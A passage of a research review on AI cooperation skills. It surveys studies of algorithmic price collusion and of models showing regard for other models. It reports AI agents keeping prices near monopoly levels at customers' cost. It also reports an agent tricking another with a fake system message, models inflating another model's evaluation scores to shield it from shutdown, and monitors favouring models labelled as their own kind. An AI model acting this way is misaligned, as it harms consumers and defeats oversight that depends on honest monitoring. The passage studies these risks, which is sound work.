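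Dafoe and colleagues also argue that coercive skills tend to cancel out when everyone improves, as when two chess players both train, while cooperative skills add up. The argument is strongest for threats that only move wealth from one party to another. For destructive threats, they rely on deterrence and point out that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction, but that is a single case. Coercive skills also cancel out only if rivals improve at a similar pace, so someone whose assistant is a generation behind would lose more often.

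Their historical argument is that large cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. But an empire can be effective and still treat most of its subjects badly.

They leave the hypothesis open and suggest looking for skills that help cooperation more than coercion. Ordinary talk may be one, because a listener who keeps being misled can stop listening. Other candidates are trusted mediators, hardware that can verify what a machine observed, and joint commitments such as contracts.

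These suggestions mostly protect the parties to a deal. They do much less for outsiders, because a cartel needs private talks and agreements that all its members sign, and customers can't protect themselves by ignoring talks between sellers.

### Pricing programs that nobody told to collude

Sellers may be able to collude without communicating. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Two programs sold similar products that cost 1 to make. If each had maximized only its current profit, they would have charged about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist selling both products would have charged about 1.93.

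The programs used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each chose from 15 prices based on both sellers' last prices, which could combine in 225 ways. It kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each price after each combination, 3,375 estimates in all, and updated one estimate per period. At first it picked prices at random, then increasingly picked the one with the highest estimate.

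The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied had no way to communicate, yet they earned 70–90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have brought. Programs set to give much less weight to future profits earned as little as 16%. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price too, and both gradually returned to the old level. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is what economists usually require before they call high prices collusion.

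Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs and also got high prices. But when they stopped the learning and forced one program to *raise* its price, its rival cut prices in 960 pairs, much as it did after a price cut. The response that looks like punishment therefore also followed a friendly move. They also calculated that the best possible deviation against the same rival would have raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average. Apparently the programs kept prices high because they had never found this strategy. Calvano and colleagues had found much smaller possible gains, usually below 0.5%. The training schedules differed, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated their tests on only five pairs trained in the original way, so the reason for the high prices remains uncertain.

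Their clearest result came from giving the programs new partners. Prices were 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level when the programs played their original partners, and 13% when programs from different training runs met. A regulator who tested each program separately might therefore find nothing wrong with either.

Q-learning is also slow. With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if prices changed every hour. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning. But according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), more advanced algorithms sometimes learn to collude much faster, and language models need no such training.

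In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told language-model agents in everyday words to maximise long-run profit. The agents could see past prices but could not talk to each other, yet they quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. The result held when the researchers later used GPT-5.2. A few lines of the instructions made a large difference. Agents whose instructions repeated the focus on long-run profit came close to monopoly profits, while agents told that a lower price could increase sales charged less, though still more than the competitive price. When the researchers replaced an agent's reasoning partway through with a passage about avoiding price wars, its prices rose substantially, so foreseeing a rival's reaction was part of the cause of the high prices.

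Whether prices stay high also depends on how sellers use a model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues found that agents could keep prices high when they chose a price every period after seeing the full history of rivals' prices, but moved towards the competitive price when they saw only a summary of their own profits and occasionally chose a range of prices to draw from. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) shows that high prices are also harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than another.

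Evidence from real markets is less direct. Fish and colleagues cite research finding that firms that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster than other firms. Collusion could explain this, but so could better information about what customers will pay.

### Models that help one another

Agents can fix prices without any goodwill towards each other. Cassel and colleagues, in a study Anthropic published in November 2026, tested for something closer to goodwill. They call it "welfare regard", a tendency to take the good of others into account for its own sake. Welfare regard is a disposition rather than a skill, but it raises the same problem, because it could sustain useful cooperation or lead misaligned agents to protect each other.

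They tested five models in seven settings, including the shared computing queue. In another setting, a model managed an agent whose code had attracted insulting comments, and the model could comfort it. In a third, a user asked the model to build an experiment that might distress another model, such as one with an impossible task. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the other model a way to leave 29% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% of the time. Averaged over all settings, Opus 4.8 showed apparent regard 38% of the time and the other models 27–32%. These averages combine very different acts, from kind words to giving up computing time, so they rank the models only roughly.

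Some of the behaviour looks like real concern. When another agent was struggling with a task, Claude kept to its own work if the agent showed moderate distress but was extremely likely to help if the distress was severe. Concern explains less well why Claude's helping depended on how the other agent was labelled. In a setting where agents shared resources, Claude helped a GPT model labelled as Claude 51% of the time and a Claude model labelled as GPT only 15% of the time. The actual model behind the label made no significant difference.

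This favouritism is a safety concern because developers often use one model to check another, and the check fails if the monitor favours the model it checks. Cassel and colleagues cite an experiment by Potter and colleagues in which all eight tested models acted to protect another model from shutdown, for example by inflating its evaluation scores. But nobody has shown that models with more welfare regard collude more, and Cassel and colleagues saw no covert sabotage in their own tests. Researchers could check whether the models that help others most are also the most lenient monitors.

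The experiment with labels also suggests an easy precaution. Hiding from a monitor which model it is checking might reduce favouritism without making the monitor less considerate in general.

### Seven capabilities compared

Modelling other minds is probably the hardest skill to hold back, because an assistant that misjudges what its user believes is a poor product. Persuasion is also commercially valuable. In the shared queue, a Gemini agent tried to get space by using a fake system message to tell a Kimi agent that the simulation was over and that it should cancel jobs. Agents generally recognised such tricks, so they already have some resistance to exploitation, but it is incomplete. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which online platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

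Commitment and disclosure depend on other parties. One company can't create a system for checking promises unless its rivals accept it, and a seller with a rotten boat has a strong reason to hide the rot. Norms are hard to enforce for a different reason: whoever patrols the lake does the work, while all the fishers benefit.

An agent that is good at finding Pareto improvements, which leave some parties better off and none worse off, can still harm anyone it doesn't take into account. For example, if two sellers consider only themselves, fixing prices is a Pareto improvement, even though their customers pay more.

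In the table, † marks judgements that rest at least partly on experiments or observed behaviour. The others rest on argument.

| Capability | Helpful use | Harmful use | Who is harmed | Will developers build it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling others' beliefs | Predicting a partner's choice | Finding weak points, or foreseeing a price war and keeping prices high† | Partners and outsiders | Yes, assistants need it |
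| Persuasion | Winning support for a joint plan | Tricking others into giving up resources† | Mostly partners | Yes, it sells products |
| Credible commitment | Contracts that prevent free riding† | Believable threats, binding cartels | Partners by threats, outsiders by cartels | Partly, because rivals must accept the same system |
| Honest disclosure | Showing that a deal is sound | Sharing prices so that sellers can match them† | Mostly outsiders | Partly, because many parties gain by hiding facts |
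| Finding Pareto improvements | Better deals for everyone involved | Deals that shift costs to others† | Outsiders | Partly: users want it, but agents still miss many such deals† |
| Following and enforcing norms | Protecting a shared resource | Punishing innocent agents, or sellers who leave a cartel | Partners and outsiders | Following, yes; enforcing, less, because others share the benefit |
| Resisting exploitation | Protecting users from tricks† | Rejecting honest offers | Mostly partners | Yes, users want protection |

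Every capability in the table has harmful uses. Commitment and disclosure are the best candidates for special effort because markets may be slow to supply them, but both can help a cartel. Funders could support versions with built-in limits, such as a system that lets a seller prove a product's quality without revealing future prices to competitors.

### Whether developers can choose

Advancing helpful skills without harmful ones first requires predicting what the skills will do. The pricing experiments make this look difficult, because small changes in instructions and data affected how close prices came to the monopoly level. Simple rules about what agents may see can also fail. When Bichler and colleagues hid rivals' prices from one agent, it could still learn from its own profits how far to undercut an agent that kept its price high, and both agents' prices could stay above cost. Predictions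 may be more reliable for a skill in a particular market than for the skill in general.

Training a model in a harmless skill may also affect its other behaviour. The Q-learning programs were so specialised that their coordination mostly disappeared with a new partner. Language models use the same parameters for many tasks, so training on one task is more likely to affect others. For example, the business training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents apparently also led it to lie and form cartels in a simulation. A direct test would be to train a model to make contracts that need both parties' consent, then check whether it had become better at making threats or more likely to make them.

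Even if developers can choose which cooperative skills to advance, research has to add something that companies would not provide. Paliskara and colleagues note that new products already let several people's agents add to one food order or work in the same channel, but in their tests, groups did worse with separate agents than with one shared agent. Anthropic likewise reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools but have trouble dealing with each other as independent peers. Companies will probably fix some of these problems themselves, because their customers will notice them.

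Developers have less reason to fix the pricing problem, since the sellers who buy pricing software profit from high prices and the customers who pay those prices don't choose the software. Independent researchers could therefore contribute more, for instance by testing pricing agents in the pairs and set-ups that sellers use. They could also study where the behaviour comes from, since Fish and colleagues say it is still unknown what in a language model's training makes it avoid price wars.
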